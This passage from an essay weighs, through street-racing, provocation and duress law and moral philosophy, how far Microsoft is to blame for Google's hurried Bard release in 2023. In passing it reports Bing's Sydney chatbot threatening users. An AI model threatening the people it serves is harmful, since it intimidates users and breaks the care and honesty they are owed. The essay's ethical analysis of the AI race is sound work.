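| Gloe (2016) | The driver who hit nobody, according to prosecutors | The driver who crashed and his four passengers | Guilty plea |

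None of these courts treated the challenger as worse than the person who accepted. Jones mentioned that the dead man had challenged Root, but reversed the conviction because of the swerve. When a bystander died, the courts upheld convictions whether the defendant had made the challenge, accepted it or never discussed a race.

This evidence is limited because the court in a manslaughter trial decides whether the defendant is guilty, and two people can both be guilty without being equally to blame. A judge is more likely to consider who started the race when choosing a sentence, but appeal courts seldom discuss that in detail. Also, challengers who die in the crash never stand trial.

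The argument for greater blame gets some support from the reason two legal scholars, LaFave and Scott, gave for letting surviving racers off. They said that the dead driver was "an equally willing and foolhardy participant". This is less true if one driver had to goad the other. If Alvarez had refused twice before Velazquez shamed him into racing, the court might have found it harder to say that Alvarez had simply killed himself. A goaded driver is still responsible for how he drives, but he did not play an equal part in starting the race.

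Google's willingness to race is hard to judge in these terms. It had kept an earlier chatbot from the public because of the risks, which suggests reluctance. But by the time Nadella talked about making Google dance, the company had announced Bard and promised to release it within weeks, so it looked more like a driver preparing to race than one refusing to.

### Leaving a race

Some racers claim that they had stopped racing before the crash. McFadden said he had slowed down between two hilltops just before Sulgrove lost control. The hilltops were 1,126 feet apart, less than ten seconds' drive at 80 miles per hour. Allbee held that this was too late, because Sulgrove would have had no time to notice and slow down. He quoted an Oregon court's remark that a racer cannot "turn his liability off like a light switch". But if Sulgrove had seen McFadden drop out and chosen to keep speeding, his choice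 might have counted as a new cause of the crash. In Hart's case too, the jury rejected a claim of withdrawal.

A racer who wants to stop being responsible for a rival's speed must withdraw early and visibly enough for the rival to react. Microsoft did not do this before Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. It limited the length of Bing's conversations in February, but this was a fix to its own product. Nadella did not describe his challenge as "exuberance" until October, long after Google had reorganised its research. His support in 2026 for slower AI development may reduce his responsibility for the race since then, but it could not affect a release three years earlier.

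### Microsoft's role

Microsoft is the principal in the release of its own chatbot. If it released Bing too early, as its trouble with Sydney suggests, its blame does not depend on what Google did. In Google's release of Bard, Google is the principal and Microsoft is at most an instigator, because Google's managers made a free and informed decision.

Alternatively, the wrong might be the race itself. A race needs at least two competitors, so Microsoft and Google would both be principals, and so would OpenAI. Yeager criticises Moon's conviction on similar grounds, arguing that a racer cannot "help" a race, because without a second racer there is nothing to help. Spectators who cheer do help, since the race could go on without them. By this reasoning, launching Bing was Microsoft's own part in the race, and only Nadella's taunt, which was closer to cheering, would make Microsoft an accessory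 to Google's conduct.

Yeager's view would suit people who object mainly to the boast, but most of the courts reject it. They hold each racer responsible for deaths the other causes, because he raced. If they are right, the first half of premise 4 is true, but it also applies to firms that provoked no one. A quiet company that launched the same Bing to take customers from Google would be in roughly the position of McFadden, who never challenged anyone but was held responsible for what his rival did. The cases therefore support blaming Microsoft for some of Google's haste, but not blaming it more than the quiet company.

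The analogy is weakest in law, because street racing is illegal and releasing a chatbot in February 2023 was not. The Iowa Code's *Drag racing prohibited* (2011) makes it an offence to race on a public road or to aid someone else's race, and defines racing as competing at speeds above the limit. Google had no comparable limit for how much testing a chatbot needed, and Microsoft had none for judging when a quick response from Google would become careless. The UK Supreme Court also held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage a crime, and here there was no crime to which Microsoft could have been an accessory.

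That doesn't settle the moral question. Racing through a crowded village was wrong before anyone passed a law against it. Pennsylvania had not yet made highway racing a separate crime when Root raced, although he was already breaking the speed limit. A company can likewise do wrong by releasing a product it knows is unsafe, even if no regulator would object.

But the law does affect what a challenge means. Goldring and Hall raced other people at the raceway all day without doing anything wrong. The track had concrete barriers, a fence for spectators and a surface that helped tyres to grip, so a challenge to race there was an invitation to do something legal and fairly safe. Someone challenged to race on a country road has no safe way to accept. Nadella's challenge was more like an invitation to the track, because Google could have answered it with a properly tested product and Microsoft would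 have had no grounds to complain.

Someone who issues a harmless challenge may still be responsible if the other person accepts it in a harmful way. In one of Yeager's examples, a man asks a thief to snatch a gold watch and the thief gets it by blackmail instead. The man is still an accessory, because he got the watch he wanted. But if he lends a burglar a crowbar to steal a television and the burglar burns the house down, he is not an accessory to the arson. Google's haste is closer to the blackmail. Nadella wanted Google to respond with AI products, and it did so carelessly by releasing Bard too soon. He could have expected this from newspaper reports.

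## What a provocateur loses, and what a provocateur owes

Self-defence law treats provocateurs more harshly than the racing cases do. Someone who provokes an attack may lose the right to fight it off, even though the attacker is also in the wrong. If the same reasoning applies to companies, Microsoft may have lost an excuse that a company that hadn't provoked its rival would still have.

### Picking a fight and pleading self-defence

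Suppose a man in a bar wants to stab a stranger and get away with it. He insults the stranger until the stranger swings at him, then stabs him and claims self-defence. The stranger did attack him, and insults are usually legal, but a court would probably reject his defence. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a person may not use deadly force against an attack if he provoked it in the same encounter with the aim of killing or seriously injuring someone.

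Many state laws went further, and *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) showed what would happen if courts applied them literally. Some denied self-defence to anyone who "provoked" an attack, so a man whose choice of house paint enraged his neighbour could not claim self-defence if the neighbour attacked him. Others denied it to the "initial aggressor", so a passenger who pushed someone aside to board a bus could not claim it if that person started shooting. Most of these states restored the right to someone who clearly withdrew from the fight, but usually not to someone who had provoked it to get an excuse for violence.

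Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, argues that aggressors and provocateurs are different, though laws often treat them alike. An aggressor throws the first punch, so his victim may hit back, and the aggressor has no right to resist a reasonable defence. A provocateur only taunts someone, which does not give that person a right to hit him. If the person hits him anyway, the attack is wrongful. People may normally resist a wrongful attack, so it is puzzling that a provocateur may not.

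In a 1999 case, a judge on Washington State's Supreme Court imagined a white supremacist who shouts racist abuse at the funeral of an African American civil rights leader. When enraged mourners rush at him, he pulls out a gun and kills several of them. The mourners should not have attacked him, but few people would accept that he killed them in justified self-defence.

### Why he loses the defence

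Robinson would allow the later defence and blame the person for creating the need for it. In one example, a camper van with a faulty muffler starts a forest fire, and the driver burns a field to stop the fire from spreading. Burning the field was the right thing to do by then, so it would be unfair to convict him of deliberate arson. He should answer only for his carelessness about the muffler. If he had started the forest fire as a pretext to burn the field, he should answer for burning it deliberately.

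This distinguishes careless people from schemers, which many of the state laws failed to do. Ferzan objects that it implies the man at the funeral was wrong to shout but entitled to shoot, when the shooting seems to be the worst thing he did.

The legal scholar Larry Alexander thinks that no special principle is needed. We can ask, at each moment, whether the person knowingly took an unjustified risk. If the man at the funeral expected his shouting to end in deaths, he had already done something terrible before anyone moved, and we can condemn him for that while letting him defend himself. Alexander also believes that outcomes make no difference to blame. If he is right, Microsoft's blame was fixed on the day it launched Bing, however Google responded, and Premise 2, that Google hurried because of Microsoft, is unnecessary. But most people think outcomes matter at least a little, and Ferzan's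 objection to Robinson also applies to Alexander.

Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, raises another problem with allowing the defence while punishing the provocation. Taunting is legal, the killing is legal if the defence succeeds, and the provocateur always meant to stay within the law, so it is unclear what makes this a crime. He answers that the provocateur has a conditional intention to kill if the other person attacks. But he argues that even with this answer, the approach would let people escape punishment for a wide variety of offences, so courts would do better to refuse the defence.

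Refusing provocateurs the defence needs a justification that does not also condemn the man with the brightly painted house, and Ferzan offers one. Provocateurs lose their right to fight back "for the very simple reason that they start the fight", provided that they know they are risking a violent response and have no justification or excuse for taking that risk. This holds even if they do not want the violence. Someone who uses an offensive word without knowing what it means keeps the right to self-defence. So does a woman who leaves her house after a bully has threatened to attack her if she does, because she is entitled to go out.

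On Ferzan's account, a provocateur loses the right to defend himself against the force he foresaw, but not against anything worse. The philosopher Lisa Hecht argues that this makes his rights depend too heavily on his predictions. A provocateur who makes a mild joke about a man's mother, knowing the man might kill over it, has no right to resist even a deadly attack, while one who says something vicious but expects only a shove may resist anything worse than a shove. A provocateur can also have less right to defend himself than an aggressor does. Someone who throws a punch may defend himself if his victim pulls a gun, because shooting is out of proportion to punching, but a provocateur who foresaw the gun has no such right.

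Hecht thinks aggressors and provocateurs both lose rights because they are responsible for an unjust threat. She compares a provocateur to someone who keeps filling the glass of a friend known to become violent when drunk. The friend poses the threat, but the person who poured the drinks contributed to it and loses some rights in proportion. The man at the funeral could therefore protect himself from the mourners to some extent, but not by killing them.

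Hecht adapts an idea from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, measuring a person's contribution by how much that person changed the probability of another's choice. Suppose that threatening to slap someone raises the chance that she will hand over her wallet from 0 to 20%. If she hands it over, the person who threatened her is responsible for 20% of the outcome. If a more serious threat had raised the chance to 90%, that person would be responsible for 90%. This measure is fairer than Ferzan's rule to people who make mild jokes, but such probabilities are hard to know, and philosophers disagree about whether contributions to an outcome can differ in size.

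### The excuse of competitive pressure

Suppose Microsoft releases a later product before its testers are satisfied, and says that Google was moving so fast that it had no choice. A company that had joined the race quietly could offer this as a partial excuse. It sounds much worse from Microsoft, which wanted everyone to know it had made Google dance.

*Duress*, the defence of someone who commits a crime because of a threat, is a closer comparison than self-defence. A person defending himself uses force against his attacker, whereas the victim of a crime committed under duress is often a bystander, and a company that cuts corners mainly endangers its users. Robinson found that many states deny the duress defence to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where threats were likely. For example, a man who joins a violent gang may be unable to plead duress when its leader later forces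 him to take part in a robbery.

By that standard, any company that knowingly and willingly enters a race has a weak excuse for what it later does under the pressure of the race, whether or not it taunted anyone. Robinson also thought it too harsh to deny the defence completely, because being reckless about getting into trouble is less bad than intending the crime that follows.

Ferzan's theory also treats Microsoft no differently from a quiet company that expected its launch to make Google rush. Both companies would lose the excuse, because foreseeing the response is enough. On Hecht's account, the loss depends largely on how much the company contributed, and Nadella's taunt contributed very little. Both accounts make an exception for people who were justified in taking the risk, so a company with a good enough reason to launch could keep its excuse. Premise 5 concerns whether ordinary competition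 provides such a reason.

The Model Penal Code rule depends on a particular intention. The man in the bar provokes a fight because he wants to stab someone and needs an excuse. A company would do the equivalent if it provoked its rival in order to justify its own haste. For example, a chief executive whose safety team refuses to approve a product might publicly mock a competitor until it releases something, then tell his board that the company can no longer wait. Nobody should accept that excuse, because he created the emergency in order to use it.

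There is no evidence that Microsoft provoked Google to justify its own launch. According to the New York Times, Nadella had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, so he did not need a race with Google to justify launching it. Microsoft may have lost some of the excuse of competitive pressure, but a company that launched without provoking its rival would probably have lost almost as much of it.

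Losing the excuse is also less harsh for a company than for a person. Hecht's strongest examples against Ferzan involve someone who would have to let himself be killed because of a joke. If Microsoft could not use Google's speed as an excuse, it would only have to test its products properly and perhaps lose some customers.

### Provoking only part of a race

Microsoft was never the only source of pressure. Suppose it releases a later product three months too early. Pressure from OpenAI and others would have caused two months of that haste whatever Microsoft had done in 2023, and the third month comes from pressure from Google that Microsoft itself provoked. On a proportional view like Hecht's, Microsoft could cite competitive pressure as an excuse for two of the months but not for the third. A court applying a simple bar would reject the excuse for all three, which seems excessive when most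 of the pressure came from elsewhere.

A race that others would have started anyway is harder to judge. Suppose Ana dares Ben to jump off a ledge. His jump makes her seem timid, so she jumps again without looking and says she was under pressure. If her dare came too late to affect Ben's decision, as Nadella's probably came too late to affect Google's, she has as much of an excuse as anyone else on the ledge.

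But suppose that Ben was standing still, and that Cal would have dared him ten minutes later if Ana had not. If Ana jumps during those ten minutes, she can't use pressure from Ben as an excuse, because there would have been no pressure without her dare. After that her excuse is better, because she would have faced the same pressure anyway. Similarly, a company that starts a race a year early loses its excuse for that year, but it shouldn't be blamed for every later year as though nobody else would have raced.

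This requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and companies have a motive to say that the race was inevitable. It seems fair to expect the company that provoked its rival to show that the race was inevitable, rather than leaving its critics to prove the opposite.

### Whether Google can say it was provoked

In criminal law, provocation can reduce murder to manslaughter, usually because the killer lost self-control. That makes him less to blame but does not clear him, since people in a rage still know what they are doing. Some scholars add that the killing may be less wrong if the victim deserved some of the harm.

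Google did not lose control in this sense. Its leaders had weeks to think, and they released Bard despite their own reviewers' objections. Individual managers may well have panicked, as the "code red" suggests. But companies have review procedures partly so that a few frightened people cannot make decisions like this on their own.

The idea that the victim deserved it doesn't help Google either. Even if Microsoft deserved it, the people who might have followed Bard's scuba diving advice had provoked no one. A man who has been insulted has a much weaker excuse for hitting a bystander than for hitting the person who insulted him.

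The threat to its business gives Google a better excuse, since search mattered far more to Google than to Microsoft. That might reduce Google's blame slightly, although Google showed it could hold back by keeping AI answers out of general search for another year. The excuse would be just as good if the threat had come from a company that never mentioned Google, because it depends on how much pressure Google was under, not on Microsoft's motives.

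Vallentyne's measure gives a rough way to picture the shares. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of Google releasing Bard when it did was as follows:

| Pressure on Google | Chance of the early release |
|---|---|
| None from outside | 20% |
| ChatGPT | 40% |
| ChatGPT and the new Bing | 50% |
| ChatGPT, the new Bing and the taunt | 51% |

ChatGPT added 20 points, Bing 10 and the taunt one. Microsoft is therefore responsible for 11% of the release, while a company that launched the same Bing without the taunt would be responsible for 10%. ChatGPT accounts for 20%, and Google is responsible for the remaining 69%. Vallentyne would treat some of Google's share as luck, because he does not hold agents responsible for inclinations they did not choose. But Google's initial 20% came from its own culture and earlier decisions, so it seems fair to count it against Google.

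By this arithmetic, if five more companies had launched chatbots that month, the chance of an early release might have risen to 90%, and Google's share would have fallen to 30%, even though its managers would have made the same decision after the same warnings. That may be a sensible way to divide a bill for damages, which has a fixed total, but blame has no fixed total. A court can sentence both the person who ordered a murder and the person who committed it to life in prison. Likewise, Microsoft can be to blame for provoking Google without Google being any less to blame for what it released.

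### What Iago should have done

Provocateurs may also have duties that other people do not. Ferzan argues that Iago would have to stop Othello from killing Desdemona if he could, even if he got hurt doing so. A passer-by should help Desdemona if they can do so safely, but Iago must accept more danger because he created the threat. If he stands by, he adds a second wrong to his lies.

The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for someone who asks another person to commit a crime and then changes his mind. To escape liability, he must prevent the crime as well as abandon his own plan. This is stricter than the rule for leaving a street race, under which a driver like Hart would only have had to drop out early and clearly enough. The difference makes sense because a provocateur, unlike an aggressor who stops fighting, often can't end the danger merely by stopping. For example, a man who has enraged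 a crowd can't calm it by falling silent.

Microsoft's best chance to do something like this came between mid-February and 21 March 2023. After the trouble with Sydney, it could have told Google what had gone wrong and which tests had missed it. Nadella could have said publicly that he would rather Google delay its chatbot than release a broken one, and that Microsoft would not mock a delay. Microsoft could also have paused the expansion of its own preview to give Google less reason to hurry.

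These steps would probably not have stopped Google, which had made promises to investors and was at least as worried about ChatGPT. But Microsoft's duty was to do what it could, just as Iago would meet his duty by trying to stop Othello, even if Othello were too strong for him. Sharing test results would have required little sacrifice from Microsoft, while pausing would have lost it some of the users it had launched Bing to win. We can fairly ask for the easier steps even if Microsoft's part in Google's haste was small. The case for more demanding steps depends on how grave the danger was and how much of it Microsoft caused.

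A company that had never dared Google to compete would have had much the same duty if it had seen its launch push Google into a careless release, just as someone who starts a fire by accident has to help put it out. But Nadella could also have withdrawn his dare.

### Nadella on slowing down

By September 2026 the danger went beyond bad advice from a search engine, and the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development. Nadella supported outside evaluators for AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). He also said there was no point in building AI unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, as Jagran's *अगर फायदा नहीं, तो आगे बढ़ाने का मतलब क्या?* reported.

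He went into more detail on the All-In Podcast on 15 September. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) gives the interview in Chinese translation. The host asked whether developers of the most advanced models really needed to slow down. Nadella answered that people must stay in control of what they build, but that the most important thing about pace was to spread the technology widely, which required competition among many kinds of models. He welcomed independent testers, as long as they did not become too close to the companies they tested and everyone could see what access they had.

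Later in the interview, Nadella compared dangerous AI behaviour to a software bug. An engineer who finds a bug that makes a database lose data has to stop and fix it. Nadella suggested that the leading labs might have seen a bug this serious in their AI agents, and said that if they had, they should hold back their releases until they fixed it.

That rule is reasonable, and stricter than the one Microsoft followed in 2023. When Sydney threatened users, Microsoft shortened the conversations and kept the product running. Sam Schillace's email about leaving problems to be fixed later shows that at least one executive had a very different attitude to bugs, even if Sydney's behavior was arguably not serious enough to justify a shutdown.

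Nadella's answer falls short as an attempt to undo a danger, because he said what other labs should do if they found a serious fault but did not mention Microsoft's part in starting the race. His support for outside testing is more useful, since it could make every company more careful, including Microsoft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella at DealBook* that Nadella also spoke in November about alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and said, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt." If he believes that, he has a strong reason to help slow a race he once welcomed.

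### Following at a distance

Nadella's business strategy may matter more than his opinions about pacing. In an October interview with Semafor, he called the leading AI labs "magical businesses" but said early success meant little in their industry. He said Microsoft's job was to build a sturdy dance floor. Neely (2026), in *The case for coming second (Semafor)*, concludes that he "has stopped trying to make anyone dance". By late November Nadella was saying he would accept models less advanced than his competitors' if they cost a fraction as much. Claessens (2026), in *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient*, put the acceptable lag behind competitors at six months. In an essay the next month, Nadella advised companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to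 AI costs*).

A company that is content to be six months behind looks a little like a driver easing off. It has less reason to skip tests, and it can learn from the leaders' mistakes and avoid repeating them. It also no longer tells its rivals that caution is embarrassing.

But Nadella's reasons are commercial. Neely points out that Nadella's doubts about the labs suit Microsoft, which already has the business customers and can profit if AI models become cheap and interchangeable. He would presumably change course if being second stopped being profitable. A good motive is not essential, since Desdemona would be just as safe if Iago stopped Othello for selfish reasons. But if a company slows down only while doing so is profitable, its rivals have little assurance that it will continue.

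A close follower can also make the leaders rush. In the Armstrong model, when everyone's capabilities are known, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. A rival six months behind with a much cheaper product gives the leaders good reason to release their next AI model quickly, because their higher prices depend on staying ahead.

Microsoft also has not stopped paying for the race. It spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026). The All-In interview article describes this spending as mainly for Microsoft's wider range of customers, but some of it supports OpenAI, which is still one of the leading companies. Microsoft is also training its own models. It is more like a driver who drops back a few lengths while paying for another car's fuel than like McFadden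 slowing down between the hilltops.

That position does give Microsoft a way to help that most followers lack. If its contracts allow, it could supply computing power for new models only to developers who let independent testers examine those models first, and hold its own models to the same condition. It would lose some business to less demanding suppliers, but it is reasonable to expect a company that helped start the race to bear more of that cost than one that did not.

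## Whether intending the rival's response adds to blame

The racing cases do not settle the second half of premise 4, that a company is more to blame if it wanted its rival to rush than if it merely expected it to. That difference would make a company that provokes a race more blameworthy than one that only takes part in it.

Suppose two companies, Acme and Dorset, launch the same AI search engine in the same circumstances. Each has a cautious rival and is sure the rival will respond by releasing a chatbot before testing is finished. Neither mentions the rival in public. In both cases the rival does rush, and its chatbot gives users the same dangerous advice about scuba diving. The only difference is that Acme, like Ana at the quarry, launched partly to make its rival rush, because a botched release would bring Acme more users. Dorset, like Dana, would have been content for its rival to take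 its time.

Acme is a clearer case than Microsoft, which seems to have wanted Google to respond but not to have needed the response to be careless. If Acme's aim doesn't add to its blame, neither does Microsoft's milder one.

Dorset's managers may even enjoy watching the rival stumble. The legal philosopher Antony Duff points out in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* that people can want a side effect without acting in order to bring it about.

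### Making it one's business

Duff thinks Acme and Dorset differ in kind. American law usually requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of promoting the crime, and merely knowing about it is not enough. Duff made his argument in reply to another legal philosopher, Michael Moore, who argued in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability* that the law could do without a separate category of accomplices, because giving someone a reason to commit a crime is one way of causing it.

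As Ferzan explains, Duff (2008) answered in *Is Accomplice Liability Superfluous?* that there are limits to what each of us has to worry about. A doctor may know that prescribing contraceptives will make it easier for some patients to have sex below the legal age. Duff thinks the doctor can reasonably say that this is not her concern and that her job is to choose the right treatment. But if she prescribed them to encourage the offence, she would have made it her concern.

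Dorset can defend itself in the same way, by saying that the rival decides how long to test its chatbot and that Dorset's job is to make sure its own product is fit to release. Acme can't say that the rival's testing is none of its business, because Acme launched partly to cut that testing short.

Moore thinks this excuses people too easily when they know what will happen. He accepts that people may sometimes expose themselves to danger from others, so a woman is entitled to jog across Central Park at night even though somebody might attack her. But a smoker isn't entitled to send her across the park at night to buy him cigarettes. The smoker isn't hoping for an attack, but he can hardly say that only the muggers are responsible for what they do.

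Dorset is in a similar position to the smoker. The people who will get bad diving advice never agreed to bear the risks of its launch. If Moore is right, Dorset has to take that danger into account when it decides whether to launch. His reply narrows the gap in blame between the companies by making Dorset look worse, not by excusing Acme.

But Moore's view makes it hard to say where responsibility ends. Ferzan imagines a reader of Stieg Larsson's thriller *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* who copies its sadistic crimes. Larsson could have foreseen that one reader among millions might do this, but few people would blame him. Duff's explanation is that Larsson did not write the book to produce such crimes. Similarly, a company that invents a good medical scanner may expect a careless competitor to sell a shoddy copy, and nobody wants it to keep the scanner off the market for that reason.

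### The risk and the reasons for running it

Ferzan has a different explanation of why Larsson is innocent and Iago is to blame, and it requires no special rule about intention. In work with Larry Alexander, she holds that culpability depends on how much risk people believe they are imposing on others and their reasons for imposing it. Larsson took a tiny risk for a good reason. Iago would be to blame even if he had lied only to torment Othello, provided he knew Othello might kill Desdemona and ignored the danger.

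Intention still counts on this view, because wanting someone to commit a crime is a very bad reason for taking a risk. Ferzan therefore agrees with Duff that most people who act for that purpose are culpable, although she allows that a few may be justified. She also agrees with Moore that people can't always ignore a danger just because they don't intend it.

Suppose the search engine does 10 units of good for its users, and the rival's haste does 6 units of expected harm to other people. Dorset weighs the good against the harm and launches, which seems justified. Acme also launches, as a careful company would, but for worse reasons, since it wants the rival to rush and so never weighs the harm.

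Suppose the search engine does only 4 units of good. A conscientious company would hold back, or wait until it could launch without setting off a panic. If Acme and Dorset both launch anyway, they impose equal and unjustified risks. Dorset does so to get its product out, and Acme does so partly to make a competitor careless. Ferzan's view gives us grounds to blame Acme more, though how much more depends on how important that aim was to its decision. Acme is more to blame if it launched only because it hoped for a botched response than if it would have launched anyway, since in the first case it endangered people to embarrass a competitor.

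### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The best-known defence of the moral importance of intention is the *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to the doctrine, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing something good, if the good is important enough to justify the harm, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another bombs a munitions factory knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Many people think only the second pilot could be acting permissibly.

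Unlike the pilot who bombs civilians, Acme doesn't need anyone to get hurt. An embarrassing mistake about a telescope would send users to Acme just as well as a dangerous mistake about diving. If the rival rushed and all of its users were fine, Acme's plan would still have worked. The harm to those users is therefore a side effect for Acme, just as it is for Dorset.

Acme does intend to harm the rival's business, but companies are normally allowed to take each other's customers, so this kind of harm doesn't support the charge. Warren Quinn, who defended a revised version of the doctrine in 1989, objected to using people, without their consent, in a way that harms them. His objection doesn't support the charge much either, because Acme uses the rival, while the people in danger are the rival's users, who play no part in Acme's plan.

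One could reply that releasing an untested chatbot is the same act as exposing people to risk, so anyone who intends the release intends the exposure. This is the problem of closeness again, and the reply is more convincing for Acme than for Microsoft, because Acme wanted the tests cut short. If the reply is right, Acme intended a risk, which is still less serious than intending an injury. Ana wants Ben to jump without looking, but we would think much worse of her if she wanted him to land on someone.

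Catholic moral theology's distinction between formal and material cooperation fits the two companies better. People who help with a wrong and share the wrongdoer's aim cooperate *formally*, which is always wrong. People who help without sharing the aim cooperate *materially*, which can sometimes be justified. A locksmith who teaches a class knowing that one student is probably a burglar cooperates at most materially, and he may have good enough reasons to go on teaching. If he offers the class so that the student can burgle a house, he cooperates formally, and no such reasons can justify it.

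This supports Duff's view, because what matters is intending that someone else do wrong, whether or not anyone intends the resulting harm. But the locksmith still has something to justify. If he knows that most of his students are burglars and he could easily check, people will blame him severely whatever his aims are. Dorset was certain that its rival would rush, so its position is closer to that locksmith's than to an ordinary one's.

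### What an action shows about the people behind it

Another way to defend premise 4 is to say that blame is a response to attitudes. P. F. Strawson made this idea influential in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He pointed out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt or malice. But you resent the contempt or malice, because it shows how little the other person cares about you.

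On this view, Acme is more to blame if its launch showed a worse attitude towards the people it endangered, which it probably did. Most of us hope that other people will be careful around strangers, and a company that hopes for the opposite has got used to treating the strangers' safety as unimportant. But a company also has a bad attitude if it knows people will be in danger and doesn't give them a thought. Strawson mentioned such contemptuous disregard alongside malice, and Dorset may be guilty of it.

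A firm can also intend its rival's early release and still care about the harm it might do. Another hypothetical company, Ellis, wants its rival to release early because it believes the public needs time to get used to weak chatbots before stronger ones arrive. Ellis worries about the rival's users, sends the rival its own test results, and would stop if it thought the early release was doing more harm than good. Ellis intends the early release as much as Acme does. Dorset doesn't intend it but is indifferent to the danger. Many people would blame Dorset more than Ellis, so they can't be responding to the intention.

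Ellis differs from Acme in why it wants the early release and how much harm it would accept to get it. An outsider who knows only that a company wanted its rival to rush should suspect a bad attitude, but should drop that suspicion if the company turns out to be like Ellis.

### Advising the pilot

Some philosophers deny that intentions determine whether an action is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that he may drop the bombs if he is aiming to destroy the factory but not if he is aiming to kill the children. He needs to know how much the factory matters and how many children will die, and he can't learn either by examining his intentions.

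The same point applies to a company's board. If Dorset's directors ask whether they may launch, a good adviser will ask how dangerous the rival's response is likely to be and whether a later launch would avoid it. The adviser wouldn't make approval depend on whether any director hopes the rival will panic, because the users face the same danger either way.

Ferzan's discussion of the film *Death Wish* suggests a counterexample. Charles Bronson's character makes himself look like an easy victim so that criminals will attack him and he can kill them. Ferzan thinks he acts impermissibly, even though his walk may look just like that of someone who is allowed to go out knowing that they might be attacked. She compares his conduct to entrapment, in which the police tempt someone into a crime. In her view, private citizens have no business testing other people's character in order to judge and punish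 those who fail.

Acme creates a test of this kind when it gives a cautious rival a new temptation to cut corners. But Acme wants to win customers, not to punish anyone, so Ferzan's objection only partly applies. A follower of Thomson could add that the man in the film does wrong because of the killing he has planned, and that his walk is dangerous because it leads to that killing. Acme's launch leads to nothing worse than Dorset's does.

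T. M. Scanlon agrees with Thomson about permissibility but thinks intention can still affect blame. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he distinguishes an action's permissibility from its meaning, which depends on the agent's reasons for doing it. On his account, people are blameworthy if what they did reveals attitudes that damage the relations others can have with them. To blame them is to judge that this has happened and to change one's attitude to them accordingly.

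This fits premise 4, which concerns blame. A regulator who found out what Acme wanted would have good reason to trust it less than Dorset, even though the two launches were identical. So would a rival considering an agreement on longer testing periods, since Acme might use the agreement to set another trap.

Scanlon's view also limits the argument for greater blame to cases of wrongdoing. If launching the search engine was permissible despite the expected haste, Acme's motive may be ugly, but it doesn't make the launch wrong. Acme's intention can therefore add to its blame only if Dorset's launch was also wrong. Anyone who thinks that Acme did something wrong but Dorset didn't has to reject Thomson and Scanlon's view of permissibility, perhaps by siding with Duff.

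The philosophical arguments therefore support a modest version of the second half of premise 4. If a launch is already unjustified, wanting the rival to rush usually makes the launch worse, because this is a bad reason for endangering people and a sign of not caring about them. How much blame it adds varies, and a company that fully expects the danger and ignores it may be nearly as bad as one that wants the rival to rush.

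### The government and the village

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw tested how much people care about such intentions. They asked 78 people to read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and set fire to food stores. Food ran short, and a group of industrial workers heard on the news that a nearby village had plenty. They raided the village, stole the food and killed innocent people. In one version, the government had planned all this to start a war. In the other, it had destroyed the food by accident and felt terrible about what followed. The workers knew of no plan in either version.

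The participants then rated how strongly they agreed that each side should be blamed for the attack. Their average rating for the government was 5.05 when it had blundered and 6.27 when it had planned the attack. Their average rating for the workers fell from 5.32 to 4.35, although the workers had done the same thing in the same circumstances.

The study compares a government that plotted with one that blundered and did not foresee the attack, so some of the rise in blame must come from what the government knew rather than what it wanted. Acme and Dorset both knew what their rival would do, which makes the rise weaker support for premise 4 than it appears.

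The fall in the workers' blame suggests that people would blame Google less if they believed it had fallen into a trap. But the workers did not know that anyone wanted them to attack, whereas Google's managers could read in the newspapers that Microsoft wanted them to respond. That gave the managers a chance to refuse, so they may have less of an excuse than the workers had.

In their second study, Phillips and Shaw told 334 people that the government had planned an attack on a particular village. The workers attacked either that village or one on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 compared with 4.27), but blamed the government about equally in both cases (6.05 and 6.01). So people don't blame a provocateur less because the plan went slightly wrong, at least if the actual victims suffer as much as the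 intended ones would have.

This result also bears on whether people treat blame as a fixed sum. In the first study, the government's blame rose by about as much as the workers' fell, as it would if the total were fixed. In the second, the workers' blame changed while the government's stayed the same.

### Who seemed to be in control

The other studies examined why people excused the workers. In Study 3, the 123 participants agreed more strongly that the government had caused the workers to attack, or made them do it, when it had planned the attack (an average of 5.02) than in the accident case (3.98). This sense that the government was in control seemed to account for about a third of the reduction in the workers' blame.

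Study 4 compared that explanation with the fixed-sum idea, using four stories and groups of 189 and 405 people. Participants thought much worse of the people who set up the situation when they had done so deliberately. In the smaller group, their average wrongdoing rating rose from 3.38 to 6.33. Participants also went easier on the people who carried out the act. The sense of control explained this leniency, accounting for about two-thirds of the effect in the larger group, while the wrongdoing ratings did not explain it.

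Study 5 tested, with 300 participants, whether people imagined a deliberate food shortage as worse than an accidental one. Participants agreed equally in both versions that the situation had caused the act, but they agreed more that the plotters had made it happen when the shortage was deliberate (5.27 compared with 3.51). Phillips and Shaw concluded that the plotters seemed to be controlling the others from a distance, even though the pressure was the same.

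If the pressure was the same, the workers were equally free in both versions, and it is hard to see why they should get a better excuse in one of them. People who hear Nadella say he made Google dance may similarly overestimate how much control he had, since his words probably had no noticeable effect on Google's timetable.

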